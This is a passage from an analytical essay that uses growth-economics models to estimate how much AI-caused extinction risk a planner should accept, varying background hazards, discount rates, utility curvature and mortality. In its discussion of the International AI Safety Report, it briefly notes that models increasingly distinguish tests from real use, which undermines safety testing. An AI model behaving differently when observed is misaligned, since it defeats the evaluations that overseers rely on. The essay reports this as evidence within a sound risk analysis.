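So even at the highest hazard tested, a planner who does not discount accepts less risk from AI than one who discounts at 2% and ignores the hazard. With γ = 3 the cutoffs are lower but follow the same pattern, rising from 2.6% to 2.7% when r is 2% and from 2 in a million to 0.3% when r is zero.

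Near log utility, the hazard can matter far more. With γ = 1.01 and no discounting, the singularity cutoff is 0.5% at the lowest fossil hazard, 27% at the superforecasters' hazard and 85% at one in six per century. The ceiling on utility is then so far away that ordinary growth closes only 0.02% of the remaining gap each year and takes about 5,000 years to close most of it. Without AI, humanity will close most of the gap if it expects to last 870,000 years, as at the lowest fossil hazard, but almost certainly not if it expects to last only 550, as at one in six per century.

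However, these near-log figures are not very reliable. Growth of 2% a year for 5,000 years would multiply consumption by a 44-digit number, which no physical economy could achieve. The results for γ = 2 depend much less on the far future, because ordinary growth closes 95% of the gap within 150 years.

### When a higher hazard lowers the cutoff

If AI raises growth to 10% a year, most of its benefit comes later, rather than all on the first day as in a singularity. This delay can reverse the hazard's effect on how much AI risk is tolerable.

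With log utility, a person's utility t years from now is v + gt, because steady growth adds the same amount every year. The discounted sum over all future years is

U = v / (r + h) + g / (r + h)²

Putting this into the general formula for the cutoff gives

δ* = (g_AI − g₀) / [v(r + h) + g_AI]

where g_AI is growth with AI. The hazard now appears only in the denominator, so raising it lowers the cutoff. The next table compares log utility with γ = 2 for an AI that brings 10% growth.

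| Background hazard per century | Log utility, r = 2% | Log utility, r = 0 | γ = 2, r = 2% | γ = 2, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 36.4% | 80.0% | 4.88% | 0.0007% |
| 0.8% | 36.3% | 79.6% | 4.88% | 0.05% |
| 7% | 35.6% | 76.6% | 4.94% | 0.41% |
| 17% | 34.6% | 72.1% | 5.02% | 0.94% |

Whether a higher risk of extinction from other causes raises or lowers the tolerable AI risk depends on whether AI's advantage keeps growing. With log utility, a person's yearly utility is 1.6 units higher with AI than without it after 20 years, and 16 units higher after 200. Today's yearly utility is 6, so the greatest benefits of AI are centuries away. A higher hazard makes people less likely to reach those centuries. It therefore lowers the tolerable AI risk, because it reduces the gain from AI by more than it reduces the loss from extinction, much of which falls in the years just ahead.

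With γ = 2, the advantage peaks at about half a unit after 20 years, then fades to 0.02 units after 200 years because both economies approach the same ceiling. The gain now comes early, while the loss continues for as long as humanity would have lasted, so a higher hazard makes the gamble more attractive.

With 10% growth under AI and r at 2%, a slightly higher hazard lowers the cutoff if γ is below about 1.37 and raises it if γ is above that. Jones prefers values of 2 or more, for which a more dangerous world justifies slightly more risk from AI. The lower range still matters because log utility (γ = 1) is a common assumption, and the British Treasury uses it in its discount rate.

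*The Paradox of Doom* reaches a similar-sounding conclusion about a different choice, whether to invest in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner argue that a greater threat makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest. That follows when people pay a fixed cost today to protect a future that has become less likely. When the choice is whether to adopt AI, the hazard also reduces the benefits of success, so the planner may become either bolder or more cautious.

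### Testing the result on another set of estimates

The same two economists calculate tolerable AI risks for a range of discount rates in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without AI. These are their cutoffs for an AI that either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30%:

| Curvature (γ) | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 69.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |
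| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

Because a hazard works like discounting, these columns can also represent different background hazards. The lowest rate, 0.2%, is close to the 0.18% annual hazard that gives a one-in-six chance of extinction per century, the highest tested here. That column therefore roughly describes a planner who assumes that hazard, has no time preference and expects a constant population.

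The cutoffs fall from left to right under log utility and mostly rise when γ is higher, in line with the formulas above. The paper says that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but its results support this only when γ is 1 or less. With γ = 2, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% cuts the acceptable risk by more than 80%.

The text also misprints the cutoff for γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate as 0.0028%. The table lists it as 0.0028, a fraction equal to 0.28%. Recalculating confirms 0.28%, which is also the figure in the paper's later discussion.

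The two economists leave non-AI extinction out of their main results. They say a small constant hazard would not change the results "qualitatively" as long as the discount rate is positive. This is right at their preferred rate of 3%, where adding a hazard of one in six per century lowers the log cutoff from 45.4% to 44.0% and leaves the cutoff for γ = 1.5 at 0.28%.

The remark is less reassuring at low discount rates. With γ = 1.5, adding the same hazard to a rate of 0.2% raises the cutoff from 0.08% to 0.13%. At a smaller but still positive rate of 0.01%, the cutoff rises about 16-fold. In one of their results, with γ = 0.7, 10% growth and a 3% discount rate, an AI future has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Adding the hazard makes that value finite and lowers the cutoff to 93%.

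A larger problem is how little risk the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* accepts when γ is above 1. Jones's γ = 2 planner accepts several per cent, while this one accepts about one in 100,000. The difference comes mainly from the value of a life-year, which Jones fixes at 6. *The Economics of p(doom)* doesn't fix this value. It sets utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level and measures consumption in multiples of that level. The paper does not state today's multiple, but its log results imply about 47,000, which looks more like a yearly income in dollars than a plausible multiple of subsistence.

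With a starting point of 47,000, the value of a life-year is about 11 times yearly consumption under log utility, 430 times with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 times with γ = 2. At Jones's consumption figure of $40,000, a year of life would be worth about $17 million with γ = 1.5 and nearly $2 billion with γ = 2. Jones values it at $250,000, or about 6 times yearly consumption. If we use 6 and change nothing else, the cutoff at a 3% discount rate rises from 0.28% to 16% for γ = 1.5 and from 0.0012% to 7.8% for γ = 2. The paper's grid is therefore useful for showing how discounting affects the cutoff, but its near-zero tolerances for γ above 1 are much too low if Jones's evidence is even roughly right.

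### Discount rates that already include catastrophe

Adding h to r assumes that r does not already include an allowance for extinction. Some published discount rates do, so adding h to them can count the same risk twice. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the fear of human extinction among the motives its discount rate may reflect.

The clearest official example is the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government. It found no ethical reason to value future people's welfare less than our own, except that they might never exist. It therefore discounted welfare at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for extinction. This rate is a background hazard of about 9.5% per century, slightly above Ord's non-AI figure of 7%, and implies an expected future of 1,000 years.

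With γ = 2 and a constant population, someone who took Stern's 0.1% as the discount rate and then added Ord's hazard would get a singularity cutoff of 1.15%. If extinction is the only reason to discount, this counts extinction twice and more than doubles the acceptable risk from AI. The correct cutoff is then 0.52% for someone who accepts Ord's estimate.

The British government's current discount rate is harder to interpret. The Green Book is the government's manual for judging whether public projects are worth their cost. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets the standard rate at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. This rate is the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for "catastrophic risk" and 2% to reflect that future people will probably be richer and so gain less from an extra pound.

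Jones's r should exclude the 2% because his utility function already makes extra consumption worth less to richer people, so including it would count growth twice. The closest official equivalent to r is the 1.5% rate that HM Treasury applies to effects on health and life, which leaves out the 2% but keeps the 1% for catastrophe. Officials keep the catastrophe term even when they test very long projects by removing pure time preference.

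That 1% never measured extinction risk alone. If it did, it would imply a 63% chance of extinction per century, far above any estimate in the range considered here. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, find that it combines existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that projects become obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They trace the term to the 2003 Green Book, which described an event devastating enough to wipe out or radically alter the returns from a policy, such as a major war, a natural disaster or new technology that makes a project useless. In their technical annexes, they report that three of the four studies behind the 1% figure had estimated people's personal risk of death, not the risk of human extinction.

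The review recommends keeping the 1%, but as an allowance for the tendency of public projects to bring the largest benefits when the country is already doing well. It would then be unrelated to extinction, so there would be no reason to include it in r. Freeman and Groom would also subtract 0.5% from the discount rate to allow for rare economic disasters. A disaster that leaves people alive but poor justifies a lower discount rate because it makes resources saved for them more valuable, whereas extinction justifies a higher one because it leaves nobody to benefit.

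The singularity cutoff depends more on how one treats the Treasury's catastrophe term than on the size of the hazard. With γ = 2 and a constant population, the cutoff is 6.1% at a discount rate of 1.5%, which includes the 1% catastrophe term. Adding a hazard of one in six per century raises the cutoff to 6.5%, while replacing the catastrophe term with that hazard lowers it to 3.6%.

Jones's own 2% rate carries a smaller risk of double counting. He includes other extinction risks in the discount factor but does not say how much of the 2% they account for. If the 2% already includes a hazard of one in six per century, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 is 7.1% with the hazard and 6.8% without it. If the 2% includes no hazard, the cutoff is 7.5% with the hazard and 7.1% without it.

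## When successful AI lowers or raises the hazard

When utility has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives can justify a far larger one. In a variant of the now-or-never model, Jones supposes that successful AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With γ = 2, the cutoff then rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI brings 10% growth, and from 7.1% to 30% if it brings a singularity.

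Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption is worth less and less as people get richer. But curing diseases and causing extinction both change how many years people live, so the planner can weigh one directly against the other.

Successful AI might also change the background hazard, for example by stopping pandemics or by making biological weapons easier to build. The same mathematics applies to the hazard as to the death rate, but the death-rate result needs an assumption about population that the hazard result does not.

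### Why lower mortality has such a large effect

The death rate is part of the effective discount rate, so halving it lowers r from 2% to 1.5%. With γ = 2, welfare at the utility ceiling is then 7 / 0.015 = 467 units instead of 350. Welfare without AI is still 325, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/467, or 30%.

Jones repeats the calculation for a planner who gives more weight to the future. These are the singularity cutoffs, with r measured before AI changes the death rate:

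| Curvature (γ) | r = 2%, same mortality | r = 2%, mortality halved | r = 0.55%, same mortality | r = 0.55%, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

A more patient planner accepts less extinction risk if AI does not change mortality, but accepts a risk above 90% if AI halves it. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate r from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes a future at the utility ceiling worth 11 times as much.

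These high cutoffs come from a larger population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts the welfare of all the extra people. After 2,000 years there would be about 22,000 times as many people as without AI. Jones uses another example to show that permanent growth isn't essential. If the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the population doubles once and then stays level. A planner who does not discount would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% for that doubling.

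But the population still doubles in this example. If births fell after AI so that the population stayed on its old path, r would remain at 2% and the cutoff for γ = 2 would return to 7.1%. Jones's planner counts a year of life the same whether it goes to someone already alive or to a newborn, but people who want to live longer themselves may well care about the difference.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) makes population the main driver of the result. This version of the model replaces births and deaths with a single growth rate, on the grounds that an AI able to double lifespans could surely affect births too. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff is 52%. The cutoff rises linearly with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify accepting almost certain extinction.

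To avoid this, harsimony makes each additional person count for less as the population grows. The cutoff falls to 36% if welfare depends on the logarithm of population and to 8% with a more sharply curved function. In this most cautious version, starting from today's population, faster population growth barely affects the cutoff, which is close to what infinite consumption alone would justify.

Houlden finds a similar effect in the model where the planner chooses how long to run the AI. There, yearly population growth subtracts from the yearly extinction risk. If AI added 1% a year to the population and carried a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone, the planner would never switch it off.

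The benefit of a lower background hazard doesn't depend on any such assumption about births. Even if the population stays constant, a lower risk of extinction means more expected years of human life.

### Splitting the benefit into safety and consumption

Suppose that successful AI multiplies the background hazard by φ. The yearly hazard is h without AI and φh with it. In the singularity case, utility is at its ceiling ū from the first day, so welfare with AI is

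U(with AI) = ū / (r + φh)

Without AI, society faces the full hazard and also spends time below the ceiling. Let C be the consumption gain, meaning the cutoff when AI leaves the hazard unchanged. Welfare without AI is then

U(without AI) = (1 − C) × ū / (r + h)

The cutoff formula, δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI), becomes

1 − δ* = (1 − C) × (r + φh) / (r + h)

The last fraction equals 1 − S, where

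S = (1 − φ)h / (r + h)

So the whole result is

1 − δ* = (1 − S)(1 − C)

The safety gain, S, is the cutoff that would apply if AI changed the hazard but made nobody richer. The two gains combine like independent probabilities, so the total is slightly less than their sum.

For example, let r be 2%, γ be 2 and the background hazard be one in six per century. If AI removes this hazard completely, φ is 0 and the calculation is:

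- Safety gain: 0.182 / 2.182 = 8.4%.
- Consumption gain: 7.5%.
- Cutoff: 1 − 0.916 × 0.925 = 15.2%.

Removing the hazard therefore roughly doubles the tolerable AI risk. With γ = 3, the safety gain is the same but the consumption gain is only 2.7%, so the cutoff is 10.8%. Most of the gain from AI then comes from safety, even though AI also brings infinite wealth.

The next table gives the cutoff for γ = 2 and r = 2% at several values of φ.

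| Background hazard per century | Hazard removed (φ = 0) | Halved (φ = 0.5) | Unchanged (φ = 1) | Doubled (φ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (fossil ceiling, genus *Homo*) | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.8% (superforecasters) | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| 4% (domain experts) | 9.0% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| 7% (Ord, without AI) | 10.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| 17% (one in six) | 15.2% | 11.3% | 7.5% | below zero |

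If the extinction hazard from other causes is as low as the fossil record suggests, the multiplier has almost no effect on how much AI risk is tolerable, because there is almost no hazard for AI to remove. But when that hazard is one in six per century, a planner should accept either a 15% AI risk or none at all, depending on the multiplier.

With these values of r and γ, a higher hazard strengthens the case for AI if φ is below about 1.04 and weakens it if φ is above that. At a φ of about 1.04, the cutoff stays near 7.1% at every hazard in the table. So "the world is dangerous anyway" is an argument for AI only for someone who expects AI to reduce the danger, or at least to increase it by no more than a few per cent.

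The curvature of the utility function still matters more than the hazard. With log utility, 10% growth and a hazard of one in six, the cutoff is 42% if AI removes the hazard, 35% if AI leaves it unchanged and 27% if AI doubles it. A planner with log utility expects so much benefit from growth that they would accept a more dangerous world to get it.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that fear of extinction discourages prevention, but they allow one exception. People who believe that a measure will reduce extinction risk can approve it and become more patient at the same time. An AI with φ below 1 would be such a measure. It lowers the total discount rate from r + h to r + φh, which produces the safety gain.

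### A coin flip to halve a tiny hazard

When r is zero, h cancels out of the safety gain, which becomes simply 1 − φ. The consumption gain is close to zero as well, unless utility is nearly logarithmic. A planner who does not discount should then accept a risk of about 50% to halve the background hazard, however small that hazard is. This table gives the singularity cutoffs for γ = 2 and φ = 0.5:

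| Background hazard per century | r = 2% | r = 0.1% | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.8% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 50.0% |
| 4% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 50.1% |
| 7% | 9.0% | 22.3% | 50.3% |
| 17% | 11.3% | 33.5% | 50.6% |

At the lowest hazard, humanity can expect to last another 870,000 years. Halving the hazard doubles this to 1.74 million years. A coin flip between immediate extinction and 1.74 million years also has an expected length of 870,000 years, so the planner would be indifferent if not for the small benefit of greater wealth, which makes the coin flip slightly better. Few people would take that gamble when humanity would have a 99.99% chance of surviving the next century without AI.

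The result assumes an undiscounted expected value and a hazard that stays lower forever. The second assumption is very hard to defend. About four-fifths of the extra years come more than a million years from now, and only 0.3% fall within the next 100,000 years. Nobody has any basis for predicting how AI will affect the hazard over such periods. If AI halved the hazard for 1,000 years and the hazard then returned to its old level, the cutoff would fall from 50% to 0.06%.

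The same change has much less effect when the hazard is high. At one in six per century, halving it for 1,000 years still justifies a 38% risk. But this gamble is easier to defend, because humanity's chance of lasting 1,000 years rises from 16% without AI to 25% with it, even after counting the 38% risk at the start.

Maximising expected value has a separate problem that a better model of the hazard can't fix. Houlden notes that a planner who does so will accept a 50-50 gamble between extinction and slightly more than double the total welfare, no matter how often it is offered. After ten such gambles, humanity's chance of survival would be less than one in a thousand. Accepting the coin flip at the fossil-record hazard counts mostly against the assumption that the reduction is permanent, because a more realistic assumption makes the planner cautious again. But someone who would refuse the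 coin flip even if the reduction lasted for millions of years must also reject undiscounted expected value.

### When AI makes the world more dangerous

If AI doubles a hazard of one in six per century, the safety gain is −8.4%. This slightly more than cancels the consumption gain, so the cutoff is −0.3%. With γ = 2 and r = 2%, the planner should therefore turn down infinite wealth for everyone even if the AI carries no immediate risk of extinction.

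The absolute increase in the hazard matters more than the multiplier. At every hazard in the range, an increase of 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points a year, or about 14% to 16% per century, is enough to cancel the benefit of a singularity. That increase would double a hazard of one in six, but it would multiply Ord's non-AI estimate by 3, the superforecasters' estimate by 20 and the lowest fossil ceiling by 1,300. If AI made other causes of extinction 100 times more likely than that lowest ceiling, the cutoff would fall only from 7.1% to 6.6%.

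A planner who does not discount the future tolerates far less added risk. If the hazard is one in six per century, a 1.2% increase in it is enough for this planner to reject even a singularity. At the lowest fossil-based hazard, the largest acceptable increase is from 1 in 870,000 a year to about 1 in 869,993. That increase shortens humanity's expected future by seven years, the most this planner would give up for infinite consumption.

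*The Economics of p(doom)* examines a similar problem, in which the extinction hazard is zero without AI but grows as AI makes the economy larger. In one version, the hazard approaches an upper limit. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner accepts a limit of 1.7% a year under log utility but only 0.009% a year when γ is 1.5. Like the paper's cutoffs for immediate extinction, the 0.009% figure depends on valuing a year of life at about 430 times yearly consumption. With Jones's value of 6, a constant added hazard of up to 0.54% a year would be acceptable, which is about 60 times higher.

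In another version, the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, so extinction is eventually certain. When γ is 1.5 or 2, the planner accepts essentially no such increase. With nearly logarithmic utility and the same discount and growth rates, the planner would adopt an AI that leaves humanity only about 50 years on average. This recommendation is even stranger than the one-in-three gamble in Jones's simpler model, and it is another reason to distrust log utility when extinction is possible.

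### Whether AI would lower or raise other risks

AI could bring φ below 1 by improving medicine and defence. It could help researchers detect a new disease early, design a vaccine quickly or find flaws in critical software before attackers do. It could also help governments check whether others are obeying an arms treaty. Cheap space travel might allow self-sufficient settlements that would survive a catastrophe on Earth. To prevent extinction, such defences would only need to protect a small population able to sustain itself.

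φ could be above 1 because AI could give more people the means to cause a catastrophe. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, which limits who can build one. Designing a pathogen depends more on knowledge, which AI can supply. Rapid AI progress could also unsettle relations between nuclear powers if one feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that militaries already use AI to identify targets and steer drones, and that the pressure to hand decisions to machines may be strongest in war.

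Fast growth could bring pollution and climate damage. Humanity could also come to depend on AI systems that humans cannot maintain. If those systems stopped working, people would have to rebuild much of their technology without them, possibly during violent conflict.

Recent evidence is mostly about misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which has made safety testing less reliable, so developers may release a model without discovering what it can do.

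This evidence does not establish that φ is above 1. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, and causing human extinction would take far more than helping a novice with laboratory work. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the same report, practical barriers to making biological and chemical weapons leave substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk. The summary also explains that it is difficult to restrict only the harmful uses, because the skills that help an attacker break into a computer system also help a defender find its weak points.

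Bengio and colleagues note that AI is already useful in healthcare and scientific research, but nobody has measured how much this reduces the chance of extinction. Evidence that AI raises the risk is easier to gather than evidence that AI lowers it, because testers can check whether a model explains a dangerous procedure, while a pandemic that AI helped to prevent would leave little trace.

Models that are already public will remain available even if society turns down more powerful ones, so the danger they add belongs in h. Only the further change that comes with adopting advanced AI counts towards φ. A pandemic that advanced AI makes possible in later decades is part of that change, so including it in δ, the one-time risk at adoption, would count it twice.

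Engineered pandemics make up about 37% of the non-AI risk that Ord itemises. With other risks unchanged, φ would be 0.63 if AI eliminated the risk from engineered pandemics and 1.37 if AI doubled it. With γ = 2 and r = 2%, the cutoff would be 8.5% if AI eliminated this risk and 6.0% if AI doubled it, compared with 7.3% if AI had no effect. For a planner who does not discount, the cutoff would be 37% if AI eliminated this risk, and no level of AI risk would be acceptable if AI doubled it. Removing every natural risk on Ord's list would lower φ by only 0.002.

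Whether successful AI lowers or raises the hazard therefore matters much more to people who give great weight to the distant future, but they have no better evidence about it than anyone else. Current findings on misuse give some reason to expect a higher hazard in the near term. They provide little evidence about a world in which advanced AI has succeeded and defenders have had decades to use it.

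### Whether extinction is worse than separate deaths

All these cutoffs treat an extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones objects to his own model on this point, because many people feel that extinction is worse. That feeling may have an evolutionary basis. Growiec and Prettner cite the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that evolution should favour a stronger aversion to risks that strike everybody together than to equally large risks that strike people separately.

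*The Economics of p(doom)* replies that any systematic extra weight on extinction would add to the discount rate, and that its results already cover a range of rates. This is right for a continuing hazard, because a planner who treats a yearly hazard h as twice its true size will add 2h instead of h to the discount rate.

The reply fails for the one-time risk of adopting AI, which is the risk Jones's objection concerns. Raising r from 2% to 3% increases the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 from 7.1% to 8.6%. A stronger aversion to extinction would then make the planner accept more AI risk, the opposite of what the objection implies.

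A better way to represent the objection is to add a penalty for extinction itself, on top of the welfare it destroys. The penalty must apply to every cause, since someone who thinks the end of humanity is especially bad should think so whether nuclear war or AI brings it about. Suppose the penalty is 350 units, the value of an endless future at the utility ceiling when r is 2%, and the background hazard is one in six per century. If AI leaves the hazard unchanged, the penalty halves the cutoff for γ = 2, from 7.5% to 3.7%. If AI removes the hazard, the cutoff falls only from 15.2% to 11.8%, because adopting AI then also prevents some extinctions that would incur the penalty.

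Increasing the penalty further lowers the cutoff towards the safety gain, S, which is 8.4% in this example, but never below it. A planner who cares only about avoiding extinction would still take some risk with AI to escape a larger risk from other causes, but would take none just to become richer.

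## When the hazard is temporary or depends on growth

A risk estimate such as one in six covers only this century. The danger might last as long as humanity does, or it might pass once people learn to control the technologies that cause it. The cutoffs so far are based on the assumption that it never passes.

Many people who think extinction is likely believe the risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the present period. This view is called the time of perils. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that species on many planets gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn restraint. In his account, some set limits on their own behaviour and survive, while the others die out. For a planner who does not discount the future, accepting this view can lower the tolerable AI risk more than a thousandfold.

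### One dangerous century or many

This example assumes γ = 2, the singularity case and a background hazard of one in six per century. The hazard lasts either forever or for 100 years, after which it drops to the lowest fossil-record level, 1 in 870,000 a year. Successful AI either leaves the hazard unchanged or immediately cuts it to that level.

| Danger without AI | Effect of AI on the danger | r = 0 | r = 0.1% | r = 2% |
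|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | None | 1.2% | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Lasts 100 years | None | 0.0009% | 0.75% | 7.4% |
| Permanent | Ends it at once | 99.9% | 65% | 15.2% |
| Lasts 100 years | Ends it at once | 16.7% | 16.5% | 14.2% |

For a planner who does not discount, the cutoff is 1.2%, as before, if the danger is permanent and AI does not reduce it. This is because infinite consumption is worth about 6.5 of humanity's expected 550 years to that planner.

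If the danger ends after a century, infinite consumption is still worth about 6.6 years. But in this case humanity has a five in six chance of reaching safety and then lasting another 870,000 years on average, so its expected future is about 725,000 years. The planner will therefore accept an extinction risk of only 6.6 in 725,000, or about 9 in a million.

The highest tolerable extinction risk from AI is far higher if AI ends a danger that would otherwise be permanent. Success then raises expected survival from 550 years to 870,000, so even a 1 in 1,600 chance of success is as good as carrying on without AI. The planner therefore accepts a 99.9% risk.

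If the danger from other causes would end after a century anyway, AI removes only that century's risk. The planner chooses between a one in six risk of extinction from other causes and a one-time risk from AI, and the same long future follows if humanity survives. The highest tolerable AI risk is therefore one in six, or 16.7%.

Without discounting, an AI that ends a temporary danger is worth an extinction risk of up to about the size of the danger it removes. That cutoff is about 7% with Ord's non-AI estimate and 0.8% with the superforecasters'. For a danger of one in six per century that would last one century, the cutoff would be 8.7% if AI took 50 years to end it. If the same danger would last five centuries and AI ended it immediately, the cutoff would be 60%.

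The 99.9% figure depends on assuming that nothing humanity learns over thousands of years will reduce the danger, but that AI will remove it immediately. These assumptions fit poorly together, because a danger that humanity couldn't reduce in all that time would probably be hard for AI to remove too.

At a discount rate of 2%, the planner puts only about 14% of the total weight on years more than a century away. The cutoff therefore depends mainly on whether AI reduces the danger within the next hundred years, and hardly at all on whether the danger lasts longer than that.

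### Why a permanent danger makes the future worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect extinction have less reason to work on preventing it than they think, unless the danger is temporary. His argument is about lowering extinction risk, but the same mathematics applies to raising it by accepting a risk from AI.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. Humanity's future is then worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

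Now suppose a project halves this century's risk but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If the risk is 20% per century, the project raises the chance of surviving this century by 10 percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, counting this one, so the project is worth half a century. If the risk is 2% per century, the project raises the chance of surviving by only 1 percentage point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the project is again worth half a century.

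If the project instead cuts the risk by one percentage point, it adds an expected five years of human existence when the danger is 20% per century and 50 years when it is 2%. Adding a 1% risk from AI removes the same number of years. At the lowest fossil-record hazard, the loss is 8,700 years. A permanent danger therefore makes a planner less afraid of AI, provided AI does not change the danger.

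Thorstad considers several assumptions that could make prevention more valuable, but high risk undermines most of them. If each century is better than the last, prevention is worth more, but the gap between its value in dangerous worlds and in safe ones also widens. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century at a 20% risk, and about 50,000 times at a 0.2% risk. If all centuries are equally valuable, even lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every century from now on is worth only five-ninths of a century.

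A time of perils can make prevention extremely valuable, but only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth 16 centuries of human survival. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his formula and table give 16. The larger number is right for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the 20% risk lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably die out before the risk falls.

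### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

One reason for hope is that humanity may become wiser. Sagan thought humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who may yet acquire patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how such gradual changes could cut the risk as steeply as the hypothesis requires. For example, a world government would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, so its reasons for preventing extinction would be at most about 20 times as strong.

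That comparison is incomplete, because a world government would also remove some causes of danger. Countries that no longer compete have little reason to build weapons against one another. But the hypothesis then depends on a political change that nobody can confidently predict.

Sagan also hoped that people would settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural dangers are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence able to control the whole Earth. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

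AI itself might end the time of perils. Thorstad mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk, but doesn't pursue it because the subject is too large. In Jones's calculation, that possibility corresponds to a very low value of the hazard multiplier, φ.

Thorstad's critics answer that the future can have an enormous expected value even if the danger probably won't pass. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that the expected future stays small only if the chance of nearly eliminating the risk is almost zero. Suppose the risk has a 99% chance of staying at one in six per century and a 1% chance of falling to the fossil-record level after 100 years. Humanity's expected future is then about 7,800 years, compared with 550 if the risk were certain never to fall.

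*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. It adds that even a constant hazard may be much lower than in Thorstad's examples. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year or less, humanity could expect to survive for 10,000 years or more.

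The critics are right about the mathematics, and Thorstad's case against the arguments for a time of perils doesn't show that the probability of such a period is tiny. But the critics offer little evidence for any particular probability either. Their reply also makes a reckless AI project look worse, because extinction would eliminate the small chance of a very long future.

### A danger that rises and then falls with wealth

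Economists have a different reason to expect the danger to fall. Safety is a luxury good, so societies give up a larger share of their consumption for it as they grow richer. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and r = 2%, today's society would give up about 3% of a year's consumption to cut this year's extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points. A society ten times as rich would give up about 26%, because it has slightly more to lose and values an extra dollar much less.

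In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner built this idea into a model of economic growth. In the model, extinction risk first rises and then falls as technology advances. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, and some find the same pattern in pollution, which grows as a country industrialises and shrinks once its people are rich enough to care about clean air.

There is some evidence that richer societies put more weight on safety. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp growth of research on alternative energy. But health spending is weak evidence about extinction, because patients get the benefit of the treatment they pay for, while a country that pays to prevent extinction shares the benefit with everyone.

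Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model. They start with state risk, which builds up for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. Every level of technology (A) has its own yearly hazard h(A), covering all human-made extinction risks including AI. The total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

total risk = ∫ h(A) × (1 / speed of progress at A) dA

The chance of surviving forever is e^(−total risk), where total risk is the yearly hazard summed over all future years. If a stage of technological development carries a hazard of 0.1% a year and lasts 100 years, its total risk is 0.1 and the chance of extinction is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the same stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 4.9%. Faster growth may raise the yearly hazard sooner, so it can look dangerous to people living through it even while it lowers total risk.

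The next step is to let society pay for safety. In the December 2024 version of the paper, people keep a share x of the consumption that technology makes possible and give up the rest to reduce the danger:

yearly hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

A positive α means that new technology raises the hazard if society spends nothing on safety. The model also assumes that β is larger than α, so society can always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Without that assumption, humanity could survive only by letting its consumption shrink to zero.

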